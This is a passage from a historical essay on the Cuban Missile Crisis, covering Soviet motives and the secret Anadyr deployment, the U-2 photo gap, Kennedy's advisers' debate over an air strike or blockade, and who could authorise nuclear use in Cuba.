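Khrushchev's resentment of the Jupiters also played a part. The fifteen vulnerable missiles in Turkey made little military difference to the Soviet Union, but he took them as an insult and often complained about them to colleagues while the Cuban plan was taking shape. He spoke of "throwing a hedgehog down Uncle Sam's pants". Radchenko and Zubok name his resentment of American behaviour in Europe and his fear for Cuba as the main causes of the operation. The Jupiters also made him more confident that it would work, because he had put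 up with American missiles on his border and expected Kennedy to put up with Soviet ones. The published notes from May contain no suggestion of trading the Cuban missiles for the Jupiters, and Khrushchev did not ask for a trade until 27 October, five days after Kennedy publicly revealed the missiles in Cuba.

At the start of the crisis, Kennedy and some of his advisers suspected that the real target was Berlin. The western half of the city was an American, British and French outpost inside East Germany, and Khrushchev had been trying for years to force a settlement there. On this theory, he would have offered to withdraw the missiles if the Western powers left Berlin. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision*, the most influential study of the crisis in the 1970s, argued that this was probably Khrushchev's chief motive. Historians have since largely dropped the idea because, as Morgan says,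 Khrushchev never raised Berlin during the crisis. The agenda for the Presidium's meeting on 22 October listed "Cuba and Berlin", but the published notes of the meeting deal only with Cuba.

Khrushchev also had political troubles. His farm reforms had failed, and Gilpatric's speech had exposed his boasts about missiles. According to the article Vandenbroeck reproduces, he also feared that if Cuba were lost, China would use the loss to challenge his leadership of the communist world. These pressures help explain why he was willing to gamble, though they do not explain why he chose missiles. Morgan ranks the defence of Cuba and the nuclear balance together as the chief motives. That seems right, although the Soviet records support the first motive directly and the second only by inference.

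### Castro's consent and the secret treaty

A Soviet delegation arrived in Havana on 29 May, posing as an agricultural mission. Its nominal head was Sharaf Rashidov, a party official, but Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, did the important negotiating, travelling as an engineer named Petrov. Castro agreed readily. In the account Vandenbroeck reproduces, he accepted the missiles as Cuba's contribution to the socialist camp's struggle with the United States, which was more dignified than asking for protection as a small country. Rashidov and Biryuzov reported to the Presidium on 10 June.

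At the end of June, Castro's brother Raúl, the Cuban defence minister, went to Moscow to work on a mutual defence agreement that would give the deployment a legal basis. Khrushchev assured him that Kennedy would do nothing and promised to send a naval flotilla to show Soviet resolve. The two governments never published the agreement.

The Cubans had good reasons to want the treaty published. An open treaty between two sovereign states would have looked much like the arrangement between the United States and Turkey. It would also have fitted Castro's view of Cuba as an ally with something to contribute. And if the missiles were meant to discourage an invasion, the United States had to know about them, or at least about the Soviet commitment behind them.

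Khrushchev feared that if Washington learned of the missiles too early, it would intervene before they were ready. He wanted a fait accompli, a change completed before the other side can prevent it, leaving that side to either accept the result or fight. Until he announced the missiles, though, they could not deter the United States, and they would provoke it if it found them.

By 22 October Khrushchev regretted part of this. He told the Presidium the difficulty was that "we did not concentrate everything that we wanted and did not publish the treaty". One option he listed was to announce by radio that an agreement with Cuba already existed. Later in the same session, after Kennedy's speech, the Presidium decided unanimously to keep the agreement secret.

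### Operation Anadyr: the plan and what arrived

The general staff named the operation Anadyr, after a river in the far north-east of the Soviet Union, to mislead anyone who heard the name. At first only four generals and a colonel worked on the plan, according to *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis*, which relies on General Gribkov's account. Most of the armed forces knew the operation only as an exercise.

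The table compares the plan of 24 May with what had reached Cuba by late October. The figures for the warheads that arrived come from Norris.

| | Planned in May | Arrived by late October |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet personnel | 44,000 troops and 1,300 civilians | about 42,000 |
| R-12 missiles | 36, with 24 launchers | 36, plus 6 for training, with 24 launchers |
| R-14 missiles | 24, with 16 launchers | none |
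| Warheads for the R-12 and R-14 | 60 | 60, of which 24 stayed aboard ship |
| Warheads for cruise missiles | 80 | 80 |
| Warheads for Luna rockets | none | 12 |
| Nuclear bombs for Il-28 aircraft | none | 6 |

Norris gives a total of 80 planned ballistic missiles, or two per launcher, while the May plan allowed 1.5 per launcher. Measured against the May plan, the Soviet Union delivered every R-12 it had planned to send. Morgan counts 164 warheads in Cuba, six more than Norris, because he includes six for the Sopka coastal missiles.

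The tactical weapons changed more than any other part of the deployment between May and October. The original plan provided five nuclear warheads for each of 16 cruise missile launchers but armed the Il-28 aircraft only with torpedoes and mines. Khrushchev added the Luna rockets in early September.

The plan surrounded the missile division with two anti-aircraft divisions with 576 missiles, a regiment of 40 MiG-21 fighters, four infantry regiments with tanks, a brigade of missile boats and coastal batteries. Two cruisers and four destroyers were to follow on a "friendly visit" in September, together with eleven submarines, seven armed with ballistic missiles and four with torpedoes. Of the submarines, only the four with torpedoes made the voyage.

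American intelligence missed about three-quarters of the Soviet troops. After finding the missile sites in October, analysts assumed that nuclear warheads for the ballistic missiles were nearby, since the missiles were useless without them. They never found any, although the first shipment had arrived on 4 October, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). McNamara learned of the tactical warheads only in 1992, when Gribkov mentioned them at a conference in Havana.

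### The voyage and the convoys

Hundreds of trains took the force to eight Soviet ports. Nikolayev, on the Black Sea, handled most of the missiles. Its cranes could not lift the larger ones, so the port brought in a floating crane that could lift 100 tons. Crews worked at night and usually took two or three days to load each missile. From July to October, 85 ships sailed to Cuba. According to Vandenbroeck, they carried about 8,000 trucks and cars, 31,000 tonnes of fuel and 24,500 tonnes of food, which suggests the Soviet force expected to stay.

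Most of the troops travelled in the holds of merchant ships, among vehicles and timber. They had to stay below deck during the day. Some fell ill and died, and their comrades buried them at sea. Aircraft flew over the ships more than 50 times. The troops had permission to fire if Americans tried to board, and orders to destroy their documents and sink the ship if they were about to lose it.

In December 1962, General Igor Statsenko, who commanded the missile division, wrote a long account of its work in Cuba, the *Report of the Commander of the 51st Missile Division* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1962). His first six R-12 missiles arrived at Casilda, on Cuba's south coast, on 9 September aboard the *Omsk*. Five more voyages brought the other 36 to Casilda and Mariel. The last missiles arrived on 16 October, the day Kennedy saw the photographs.

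Soviet and Cuban forces hid the missiles' arrival at the ports and their movement by road. Crews unloaded missiles only at night, with the ships and harbours blacked out. A Cuban battalion of 300 men guarded the approaches on land, trusted fishermen watched the sea, and divers checked the hulls every two hours. The missiles left for their sites between midnight and five in the morning, at times known only to Statsenko. Soviet soldiers wore Cuban uniforms and used memorised Spanish phrases because they could not give orders in Russian. The Cuban army staged road accidents to explain the closed roads, and columns of heavy vehicles set off along other routes an hour or more beforehand as decoys. Statsenko thought that only fifteen Cubans knew about the missile troops by the end.

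Other cover stories were careless. Statsenko's survey party flew to Havana on 12 July as civil aviation specialists, which is how *Pravda*, the party newspaper, described them. In Cuba they were supposed to pose as agricultural specialists, but nobody had told them about the change or warned the Soviet embassy that they were coming, and they waited at the airport for three hours. Their hosts later housed them in a group of military buildings that local people knew well. Storms forced a flight carrying more officers to divert to the Bahamas, where American tourists photographed the plane and its passengers.

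### How close the missiles came to being ready

Khrushchev needed to keep the missiles secret only until they were ready. The R-12 regiments had to be ready by 1 November, eighteen days after an American U-2 photographed the sites. The R-14s needed much longer because their launch sites took about four months to build. The last R-14 battalion was due to be ready on 1 January 1963. When the blockade was announced, 24 of the 35 ships assigned to the missile division had unloaded. The two R-14 regiments had only a few advance units in Cuba and none of their missiles.

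Statsenko reported that one R-12 regiment was ready on 20 October and that all 24 launchers could have fired by the 27th. Norris counts only six to eight as operational by 28 October. Part of the difference is that regiments Statsenko called "ready" still needed 10 to 16 hours to launch, partly because most of the warheads were in a central depot more than 100 km away. One regiment was 480 km from the depot and needed 24 hours to launch, until its warheads were moved closer on the night of 26 October. Statsenko also had a reason to overstate readiness, since he was reporting to his superiors on his own division.

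### Why the camouflage failed

Biryuzov had returned from Cuba in June convinced that palm trees would hide the missiles. Radchenko and Zubok point out that he was an artilleryman who knew little about missiles. At a meeting with Khrushchev that month, Aleksei Dementyev, a Soviet military adviser in Cuba, began to explain that nobody could hide the missiles from U-2s, but Malinovsky kicked him under the table to silence him.

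In July, Statsenko's surveyors found that the palm groves had about 50 trees to a hectare, 12 to 15 metres apart, with crowns three or four metres wide. Even at four metres, the crowns would cover only about 630 square metres of each hectare, or one-sixteenth of the ground. An R-12 launch area covered six to ten square kilometres and contained vehicles, cables, fuel equipment and several hundred men. Radchenko and Zubok believe the officers' warning never reached Khrushchev.

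The surveyors examined 151 areas to find ten launch sites. They recommended some sites that were better than those used, in hilly country with thick vegetation, where slopes of 40 to 50 metres would have hidden the equipment from the side. Their superiors rejected the first group because it did not match the general staff's directive, and the second because it lay under an international air route. The Cuban government had also asked that no site exceed 400 to 500 hectares or displace more than six to eight families. Statsenko thought this reasonable request had crowded his equipment together.

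Cuba's ground and climate caused more trouble. Soviet troops normally dug shelters, but the rocky soil and heavy rain forced them to live in tents. Statsenko called the tent camps one of the main signs that gave the force away. Because of the soil, his men also had to lay crushed stone around the launch pads and pour concrete strips for the vehicles. The stone and concrete were much harder to hide than the missiles. Their camouflage nets were made for temperate vegetation and stood out against tropical leaves. The temperature passed 38°C, and the Wilson Center describes complaints of corroded equipment, failed fuses and generators that cut out. Cuban power stations ran at 60 hertz, which Soviet military equipment could not use. Statsenko wrote that someone should have known this before the survey began.

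The New York Review of Books also notes that analysts in Washington found that the three sites photographed on 14 October were identical to known launch sites in the Soviet Union. Cables connecting the equipment limited how far apart the crews could place it, even where there was cover. The Soviet Union shipped concrete arches to Cuba for the warhead bunkers, although Cuban factories could have made suitable parts. Statsenko listed the arches among the clues to what kind of troops had arrived.

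Kennedy's analysts had confirmed the presence of missile units from high-altitude U-2 photographs a week before 22 October, but Statsenko was reluctant to admit how much the photographs had revealed. He wrote that high-altitude pictures gave the Americans only a general idea of where the troops were, and that the Americans confirmed the presence of missile units only when they flew low over the sites after 22 October. He was judging mainly from pictures in *Time* magazine.

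Haste made the deployment harder to hide. The missile division moved after almost every other Soviet unit, so from September the ports received mostly missile equipment, which made it easier for observers to guess what it was. Statsenko would have sent his units earlier, mixed in with the anti-aircraft troops, and shipped cement and timber separately as commercial cargo. After the general staff shortened his deadlines on 8 September, his men worked day and night on the launch pads and left much of the camouflage unfinished. At the R-14 sites, a separate construction organisation worked mostly in daylight and stored its materials in the open.

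Statsenko doubted that any camouflage would have hidden the missiles while American planes could fly over Cuba. By his figures, Cuban radar had detected only about a fifth of the American reconnaissance flights since August, though his monthly counts add up to more than the total he gives. The Soviet air defences on the island were ready by 1 October and could shoot down a U-2. Statsenko said he did not know why they had to wait until 26 October, ten days after Kennedy had seen the photographs, for permission to switch on their surveillance radar.

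## Why Washington would not accept the missiles in Cuba

The Soviet anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba helped to hide the nuclear deployment even before any were fired. American officials were so worried about losing a U-2 that they kept the planes away from western Cuba for five weeks, though some of the first nuclear missiles were going there.

### The gap in the photographs

A U-2 found the first anti-aircraft site on 29 August 1962, and another flight found more on 5 September. The missiles there were V-75s (SA-2 in NATO's naming), the type that had brought down a U-2 over the Soviet Union in 1960.

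*The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005) traces the gap to a meeting on 10 September. Two incidents far from Cuba had just made the U-2 flights look riskier. On 30 August a U-2 had strayed into Soviet airspace for nine minutes, and on 9 September another, flown by a pilot based in Taiwan, had disappeared over China. Bundy cancelled the last flight over Cuba planned for September and called officials to his office. Rusk wanted no more incidents while he was negotiating over Berlin. He also argued that losing a plane inside Cuba would jeopardize the flights along its coast, which the United States had a clear right to make. The group replaced the cancelled flight with four shorter ones, two over international waters and two across small parts of central and eastern Cuba. Bad weather then delayed the flights, because the CIA called off any flight when forecasters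 expected clouds to cover more than a quarter of the sky.

Missile equipment reached the San Cristóbal area, west of Havana, on 17 and 18 September. A U-2 could have photographed it from then on, but American analysts did not see it until 15 October.

John McCone, the CIA's director, had expected the Soviet Union to send nuclear missiles to Cuba. His memorandum of 31 October, *Soviet MRBMs in Cuba*, records that he raised the possibility of medium-range missiles as early as 10 August. He reasoned that the Soviet Union knew it was behind in nuclear missiles and would try to catch up, and that the V-75 anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba must be there to protect something more valuable than sugar cane. His colleagues could fairly answer that Moscow had sent V-75s to other friendly governments without nuclear missiles following. McCone also damaged his own case by proposing, in the same weeks, a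 fake attack on the American naval base at Guantánamo as a pretext for overthrowing Castro. He then spent a month on his honeymoon in France, and the cables he received there did not mention the cut in U-2 flights.

On 19 September the intelligence agencies judged in a joint estimate that the Soviet Union could gain considerable military advantage from missiles in Cuba, but that sending them would be a much greater risk than Moscow had ever taken with the United States. They also assumed that any missiles would come only after the anti-aircraft network was finished. Both judgements depended on Khrushchev seeing the danger as they did, but he had persuaded himself that Kennedy would tolerate the missiles.

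When McCone returned, the head of the photographic centre showed him a map of what the U-2s had covered since early September. McCone took it to a meeting on 4 October and objected that the planes had not photographed the western end of the island for more than a month. After a heated argument over who had imposed the limits on flights, officials began to relax them, and a U-2 crossed western Cuba on 14 October. *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Heitchue, 2022) quotes two scholars of deterrence, Alexander George and Richard Smoke, who called the episode a near-failure of intelligence because the first missiles were almost ready.

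### Identifying the missiles

The CIA's memorandum of 16 October, which Alpha History reproduces, describes two sites photographed in the Sierra del Rosario mountains, about 50 nautical miles from Havana. One contained 14 large tents, 15 smaller ones and 75 vehicles. At the other, analysts saw four unusual vehicles or pieces of equipment that could have raised missiles upright for firing. A third area nearby looked like a military camp.

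Kennedy's advisers questioned this evidence closely at a meeting on the evening of 16 October, which he secretly recorded. Naftali and Zelikow edited the transcript, *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. Bundy said it would be catastrophic to act on a bad guess and asked how anyone knew what a given Soviet missile could do. General Marshall Carter, McCone's deputy, answered that the sites matched ones in the Soviet Union, with four launchers in a line, and that the United States had followed Soviet test firings for years. The United States also had information from Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for the West. McNamara said he had spent part of the day trying and failing to prove that these were not medium-range missiles.

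The analysts identified the type of missile correctly but got some details wrong. Carter thought on the 16th that the missiles used solid fuel. Two days later the analysts decided the missiles probably ran on liquid propellants, with nitric acid as the oxidiser. They also expected the R-12 to carry warheads of two to three megatons, at least twice the yield Norris gives.

### What the missiles would have added to a Soviet attack

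An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States, while an R-12 could reach Washington from western Cuba in about 13 minutes. The loss of warning was greater than the difference in flight time, because America's early-warning radars faced north, towards the shortest route from the Soviet Union. Three intelligence bodies pointed out on 18 October, in the State Department's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* (1962), that these radars could not detect a missile coming from Cuba. Strategic Air Command kept part of its bomber force ready to take off at about 15 minutes' notice. Those bombers might have escaped an attack from the Soviet Union, but an unannounced salvo from Cuba could have caught them on the ground.

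How much the deployment would have added to Soviet strength depends on what one counts. All the figures below assume that Moscow had completed the deployment it planned in May 1962.

- **Missiles in the first salvo:** 42 ICBMs in the Soviet Union and 40 launchers in Cuba make 82, almost twice as many.
- **Missile warheads, including those for reloading:** 42 and 60 make 102, about two and a half times as many.
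- **All weapons that could reach the United States, including those on bombers:** 300 to 320 and 60 make 360 to 380, an increase of about a fifth.

Morgan writes that the missiles would have doubled or tripled the number of warheads able to reach the United States, but he must be leaving out the bombers. That is reasonable for a surprise attack, because bombers would have taken hours to arrive and given the Americans time to respond. American officials used the CIA's higher count of 60 to 65 ICBMs, so to them the 24 R-12 launchers alone meant an increase of about 40 per cent.

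From San Cristóbal, the R-12 could reach the south-eastern United States and much of Texas. Norris lists Washington, Cincinnati, New Orleans, Houston and Dallas among the cities in range. The B-52 bases in range included Barksdale in Louisiana, roughly 1,500 km away, and Carswell in Texas, roughly 1,800 km away. Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Nebraska was just beyond the R-12's range but well within the R-14's. The intelligence bodies wrote that, with both types in place, the Soviet Union could strike almost any target in the United States.

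The State Department's *October 27, 1962* lists a two-page assessment of the bases' military significance that Raymond Garthoff, a specialist on the Soviet military at the department, wrote for his superiors that day. Portland State University's *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962*, a summary based on later accounts by Garthoff and McNamara, states that in the worst case the Soviet Union, once it had missiles in Cuba, could in theory have destroyed 80 to 85 per cent of American strategic weapons in a first strike. The United States could still have destroyed the Soviet Union in return. If 15 to 20 per cent of the roughly 3,500 weapons in Norris's count had survived, 525 to 700 would have been left, more than the Soviet Union could have sent against the United States in the first place. Norris's count assumes that American forces were on full alert. In a surprise attack, many of the bombers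 would not have been loaded, so fewer weapons would have been left.

A Soviet first strike would therefore have been suicidal with or without the Cuban missiles, but American planners could not ignore them. The R-12s stood in the open on mobile launchers, with no protective walls. Carter said ordinary rifle fire could damage them, and each launcher would have needed about five hours to reload. The R-12s were as exposed as the Jupiters in Turkey, and this exposure made both look like preparations for a first strike.

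### McNamara against the Joint Chiefs

On the evening of 16 October, Bundy asked how much the missiles changed the strategic balance. McNamara said he had asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, that afternoon and they had answered "Substantially," but his own answer was "Not at all." Bundy leaned towards McNamara's view. Carter wrongly told the meeting that the intelligence analysts had also seen no improvement in the Soviet position. Naftali and Zelikow point out that the agencies had unanimously believed the opposite in September.

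General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, made a more moderate military argument. He accepted that, looked at coldly, these were only a few more missiles aimed at the United States. But he said they could become an important addition to the Soviet force, and nobody knew how many more would follow. Kennedy imagined how the force might grow. The Soviet Union would get its first missiles ready, so that attacking them became too dangerous, and then add air bases and more missiles. On 19 October the intelligence bodies judged, in a second *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba*, that Moscow meant Cuba to be "a prime strategic base" rather than "a token show of strength."

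McNamara and the Chiefs were partly answering different questions. McNamara asked whether the United States could still destroy the Soviet Union after being attacked. It could, and he thought nothing else about the balance mattered very much. The Chiefs had to plan for fighting a war, in which more Soviet missiles, arriving with less warning, would destroy more American bombers and cities. Both were right on the figures. But McNamara's "not at all" went too far if it meant that the missiles had no military effect. He did not treat them as harmless himself. According to a record published by the State Department, after analysts found sites for the longer-range R-14s, he telephoned McCone at home early on 18 October, greatly concerned, and wanted quicker and more decisive action.

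Kennedy came closer to McNamara's view. "What difference does it make?" he asked on 16 October, since the Soviet Union already had enough weapons to blow up the United States. He called the contest "a political struggle as much as military." Publicly, however, he implied in his speech of 22 October that the deployment was overturning the nuclear balance, as Barton Bernstein notes in the Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*. McNamara had told him six days earlier that it was not.

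### Kennedy's warnings and the Soviet denials

The political trouble began with two statements Kennedy made in September, after the discovery of the anti-aircraft sites. On 4 September, the White House said it had no evidence of Soviet bases or offensive missiles in Cuba, and that if this changed "the gravest issues would arise" (quoted in Commentary's *The Missiles of October Twenty Years Later*).

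On 13 September Kennedy repeated the warning at a press conference. McNamara later summed it up as a promise to act if Cuba acquired the capacity for offensive action against the United States.

Kennedy had warned Moscow not to put missiles in Cuba, a step his analysts did not expect Khrushchev to take. The warnings answered critics at home who wanted action against Cuba, and seemed to carry little risk. But they came too late to deter Khrushchev. Bundy reminded the president on 16 October that Moscow had probably made its decision before the warnings, and Soviet records confirm that it had. Kennedy wondered whether he should have spoken before the summer. He also saw that he had committed himself to respond: "Last month I should have said that we don't care." Because he had said the opposite, he thought that doing nothing would increase the danger by showing Khrushchev that he could ignore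 an American warning.

The Soviet government made it harder for President Kennedy to back down by denying that it was putting missiles in Cuba. On 11 September its news agency, TASS, announced that Soviet rockets were so powerful that they did not need sites outside the Soviet Union. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, gave private assurances to Robert Kennedy and to Charles Bohlen, one of the president's experts on the Soviet Union. Robert Kennedy believed that Dobrynin did not know about the missiles. A secret CIA study of Soviet policy (1964) later discussed the September denials under the heading "The Use of the Flat Lie". On the morning of 16 October Khrushchev told the American ambassador in Moscow that he would do nothing to worsen relations before the American elections.

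Gilpatric thought the Soviet lies would help Kennedy explain his actions to the public. In his speech of 22 October, Kennedy stressed that the build-up had been secret and said the country could not accept it "if our courage and our commitments are ever to be trusted" (quoted in The Wilson Quarterly's *Cuban Missile Crisis Legacies and Lessons*, 1982).

### Elections, Berlin and Latin America

Congressional elections were due on 6 November. Kenneth Keating, a Republican senator from New York, had been accusing Kennedy of timidity over Cuba, and on 10 October he told the Senate that work had begun on at least six missile sites. Morgan calls Cuba Kennedy's weak point at home and thinks mishandling it could have cost the Democrats seats, perhaps even their majority. Kennedy was alert to this political risk. On 1 September he had ordered the CIA to keep the news of the anti-aircraft missiles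 secret until the White House chose to release it.

McNamara told colleagues after the evening meeting on the 16th that the missiles were "primarily a domestic political problem." In context, he was talking about the September promise rather than votes. The president had said that he would act, so the government needed to find some form of action. The elections probably made breaking that promise more damaging for Kennedy, but it would have hurt him abroad too.

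Kennedy most feared the consequences for Berlin of accepting the missiles. He expected that once they were ready, Khrushchev would "squeeze us in Berlin", where American troops were surrounded and the main protection was the threat of nuclear war. If Kennedy backed down over Cuba after two public warnings, Khrushchev might doubt his promises to defend the city. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, used the same argument to call for an attack on Cuba, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis October 16, 1962*. But Berlin was also a reason for restraint. Rusk suspected that Khrushchev might be trying to provoke an attack on Cuba as an excuse to move against Berlin, and Taylor opposed an invasion partly because it would tie down forces that might be needed there.

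Officials also worried about the missiles' effect on Latin America. Robert Kennedy imagined Castro threatening to fire the missiles if American troops intervened in Venezuela. Edwin Martin, the State Department official responsible for the region, thought the direct threat mattered less than the impression that the United States had "sat back and let them do it to us."

### The comparison with Turkey

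On the evening of the 16th Kennedy was still puzzled about what Khrushchev could gain. He said it was as if the United States suddenly began to put a large number of medium-range missiles in Turkey, which would be "goddamn dangerous". Bundy replied, "Well, we did, Mr. President." Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, added that the United States had done it in England too. Kennedy objected that this had been five years earlier.

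The offer was five years old, but the missiles in Turkey had been operational for only a few months. Kennedy knew about them, since he had asked in August how to get them out. At the morning meeting on October 16, he asked how many weapons the United States had in Turkey and was told about fifteen Jupiters, according to the transcript published by the JFK Library. He may have been speaking loosely, or thinking of a larger force.

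Johnson then said that the United States had sent missiles to Europe when it was short of ICBMs, and suggested that Khrushchev was now doing the same. That morning Rusk had passed on McCone's theory that Khrushchev wanted Americans to learn what it was like to live under such missiles. Kennedy's advisers thus understood the parallel from the first day. It helped them explain what Khrushchev had done but did not persuade them to accept the missiles.

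### The readiness deadline

At the first meeting, McNamara proposed that any air strike come before the missiles were operational, because the United States could not be sure of destroying them all before one was launched. He said he would strongly oppose an attack if he saw a warhead at a working launcher. Rusk was not convinced that this was the critical point. Firing the missiles would mean general nuclear war, and he thought Moscow would weigh that decision whatever happened to the sites. McNamara answered that nobody in Washington knew how Moscow communicated with the sites or who controlled the warheads.

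At first the analysts expected the whole group of missiles to be ready within two weeks, though one might be ready much sooner. By the 18th they thought that crews could launch sixteen missiles within 18 hours of an order. The next day they gave these estimates:

| Area | Missile | Launchers | Expected to be operational |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Cristóbal | R-12 | 8 | already |
| Sagua la Grande | R-12 | 8 | within one week |
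| Guanajay, first site | R-14 | 4 | within six weeks |
| Guanajay, second site | R-14 | 4 | 15 to 30 December |

Under McNamara's rule, the time for a safe air strike was running out before Kennedy had chosen a policy. The deadline was less strict than the rule implied. The Joint Chiefs were willing to attack even if the missiles were operational, since they did not believe that the Soviet Union would start a nuclear war. The risk of an attack changed from day to day with the number of missiles that might survive it and be fired.

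Washington also had to act before its discovery leaked. McNamara guessed that the news would reach Congress or the newspapers within a week. Once Khrushchev knew that the Americans had found the missiles, his crews could hide them or hurry to prepare them, and the United States would lose the advantage of surprise.

### The choice of a quarantine

Kennedy ruled out doing nothing because of the warnings he had given in September, and he saw little merit in diplomacy alone. Rusk suggested privately telling Castro that Moscow was putting him in danger and might abandon him in exchange for concessions in Berlin, but he put the chance of Castro breaking with Moscow at perhaps one in a hundred. A private message to Khrushchev would reveal that Washington knew about the missiles, and McNamara thought that once talks began, the missiles would become operational and an attack would no longer be possible.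 Bundy expected complaints from European allies, who had lived within range of Soviet missiles for years and would ask why Americans could not do the same.

An air strike was the early favourite. On the morning of the 16th, Kennedy said that the United States was certainly going to take out the missiles, leaving open how much else to bomb. He preferred to strike only the missiles, and Bundy agreed that this would be a proportionate response. McNamara put the minimum strike at 50 to 100 sorties (flights by single aircraft). The Chiefs also wanted to destroy the airfields, aircraft and anti-aircraft sites, which could take 700 to 1,000 sorties a day for five days. McNamara thought that a broad attack might kill two or three thousand Cubans. The Chiefs would rather have done nothing than strike only the missiles, because the smaller strike would leave Cuban and Soviet aircraft free to bomb Florida,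 which had almost no defence against low-flying planes.

Neither version was certain to work. Taylor told Kennedy that a strike would never destroy every missile, and Robert Kennedy asked what would stop the Soviet Union from sending more six months later. McNamara was almost sure that Moscow would respond with force somewhere. Norris recounts that Acheson, who favoured a strike, predicted that the Soviet Union would retaliate against the missiles in Turkey and that the United States would then have to destroy a missile base inside the Soviet Union. Asked what would happen next, Acheson said he hoped that cooler heads would prevail.

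An invasion would have prevented any future missile deployment in Cuba, but it would have required at least 90,000 troops, and as many as 250,000 under the existing war plan. It would also have followed days of bombing, so it carried all the risks of the air strike and more. Even Taylor opposed it at this stage.

A blockade first came up as an addition to an air strike, to stop the Soviet Union from replacing what the bombs destroyed. On the evening of October 16, McNamara offered it as an alternative. The Navy would search ships and turn back offensive weapons, planes would watch Cuba constantly, and the United States would threaten a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union if anyone prepared to fire the missiles. He admitted it was not a perfect solution, but told his colleagues to wait until they had worked on the other options. Bundy pointed out that the Navy would have to shoot at any ship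 that refused to stop. George Ball wondered whether a blockade might involve the country more deeply than an attack.

The blockade's most serious weakness was that it could not remove the missiles already in Cuba, and both the Chiefs and Kennedy doubted that it would succeed. Its advantage was that it did not have to succeed at once. It required no deaths on the first day, and it left Khrushchev to decide whether his ships would challenge the Navy. If it failed, Kennedy could still order an air strike, an action he could not undo. The blockade also had some military value because it could keep out the R-14 missiles, none of which had arrived. Without them, the missiles in Cuba could not reach most of the northern and western United States.

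On the afternoon of 20 October, Kennedy met with the National Security Council (1962). He had heard that eight R-12 missiles were ready to fire, which made it more likely that the Soviet forces would answer an air strike with nuclear weapons. He chose the blockade and kept an air strike in reserve. He called the blockade a quarantine, which sounded less like an act of war.

When Kennedy announced his decision two days later, he kept most of McNamara's package, including the threat to treat any nuclear missile fired from Cuba at a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States and to retaliate against the Soviet Union. But he demanded that Khrushchev remove the existing missiles, which McNamara's proposal of October 16 would have left in place under surveillance.

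## How local commanders and allies could have started a nuclear war

Kennedy had threatened to hold the Soviet Union responsible for any nuclear missile fired from Cuba, but Khrushchev was not entirely sure that he controlled the weapons there.

A government that keeps its nuclear weapons at home has to control only its own forces, over communication lines it can protect. If it sends the weapons abroad, its orders pass through a distant commander, and an enemy may cut communications with him. The enemy may also attack the commander and his men first, which gives them a stronger reason to fire early than the leaders at home have. The host government gains some influence over the weapons, even without a formal say, and may accept risks that their owner would not. Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, found all of these problems in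 Cuba.

### Who could order a nuclear launch in Cuba

According to Kramer, Khrushchev seriously considered putting the Soviet forces in Cuba, including the Luna rockets and Il-28 bombers, under Castro's direct command, but decided against it. The draft defence treaty left each country's troops under their own government. General Issa Pliyev, an old friend of both Khrushchev and Malinovsky, took command of the Soviet force.

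Malinovsky and Zakharov signed the orders to Pliyev on 8 September 1962. Under the orders, only the Soviet government could decide to send the force into combat, but the rules varied by weapon. The captains of the torpedo submarines received separate instructions by word of mouth, according to the National Security Archive (2012).

| Weapon | Who could order its use |
|---|---|
| R-12 and R-14 missiles | Moscow |
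| Cruise missiles aimed at the American base at Guantánamo | the General Staff in Moscow |
| Luna rockets and Il-28 bombers | no separate rule |
| Anti-aircraft missiles (not nuclear) | Pliyev |
| Nuclear torpedoes | the submarine's captain, if an American attack holed the hull |

The defence ministry drafted a second order, dated 8 September, that would have let Pliyev decide on his own to use tactical nuclear weapons against an invasion. According to Kramer, it would have applied only if Pliyev had lost contact with Moscow and his other means of defence had proved insufficient. Malinovsky never signed the order. The National Security Archive (2013) notes that the United States had a very similar policy at the time.

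At the Havana conference in 1992, General Gribkov said that commanders in Cuba had this authority because Malinovsky had given it to them orally before they left. Other Soviet veterans have said the same. Kramer, writing three years later, denies that Pliyev had it at any time during the crisis. Both accounts could be right if Malinovsky gave the commanders the authority in the summer and withdrew it in October. But an oral instruction leaves no written record, so the evidence that he gave it is mostly veterans' memories.

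Little physically prevented local officers from firing the tactical nuclear weapons if enough men along the chain of command cooperated. The National Security Archive and Kramer agree on this, but the Archive believes that crews needed codes from Moscow to fire the R-12s, while Kramer writes that none of the nuclear weapons in Cuba had technical safeguards.

### Moscow's orders from 22 to 27 October

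On the evening of 22 October, the Presidium waited for Kennedy's speech, fearing he would announce an invasion. The CPSU Central Committee's notes of the meeting, *Presidium Protocol 60* (1962), show Khrushchev wavering. He first proposed that Pliyev's forces should not use nuclear weapons initially, then that they should use the tactical ones against an airborne landing but hold back the long-range missiles until Moscow ordered otherwise. Malinovsky advised waiting until 1 a.m., apparently because an early order might give the Americans grounds for using nuclear weapons.

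The text of Kennedy's speech then arrived, announcing a blockade. In a telegram dated 22 October, Malinovsky told Pliyev to prepare to repel an invasion alongside the Cuban army, but without the missile division or any of the nuclear warheads. A general would not have had to disobey Moscow to start a tactical nuclear war in Cuba, since Khrushchev himself had considered ordering one.

According to Kramer's reconstruction of a cable sent on 26 October, Pliyev told Moscow that Castro wanted him to prepare for a nuclear strike. Pliyev said he had decided to move warheads closer to the missiles, and he asked Moscow to approve this and to let him prepare tactical missiles for launch if the Americans invaded. Moscow refused both requests, but its reply may have come too late to stop the transfer of warheads to the most distant R-12 regiment that night.

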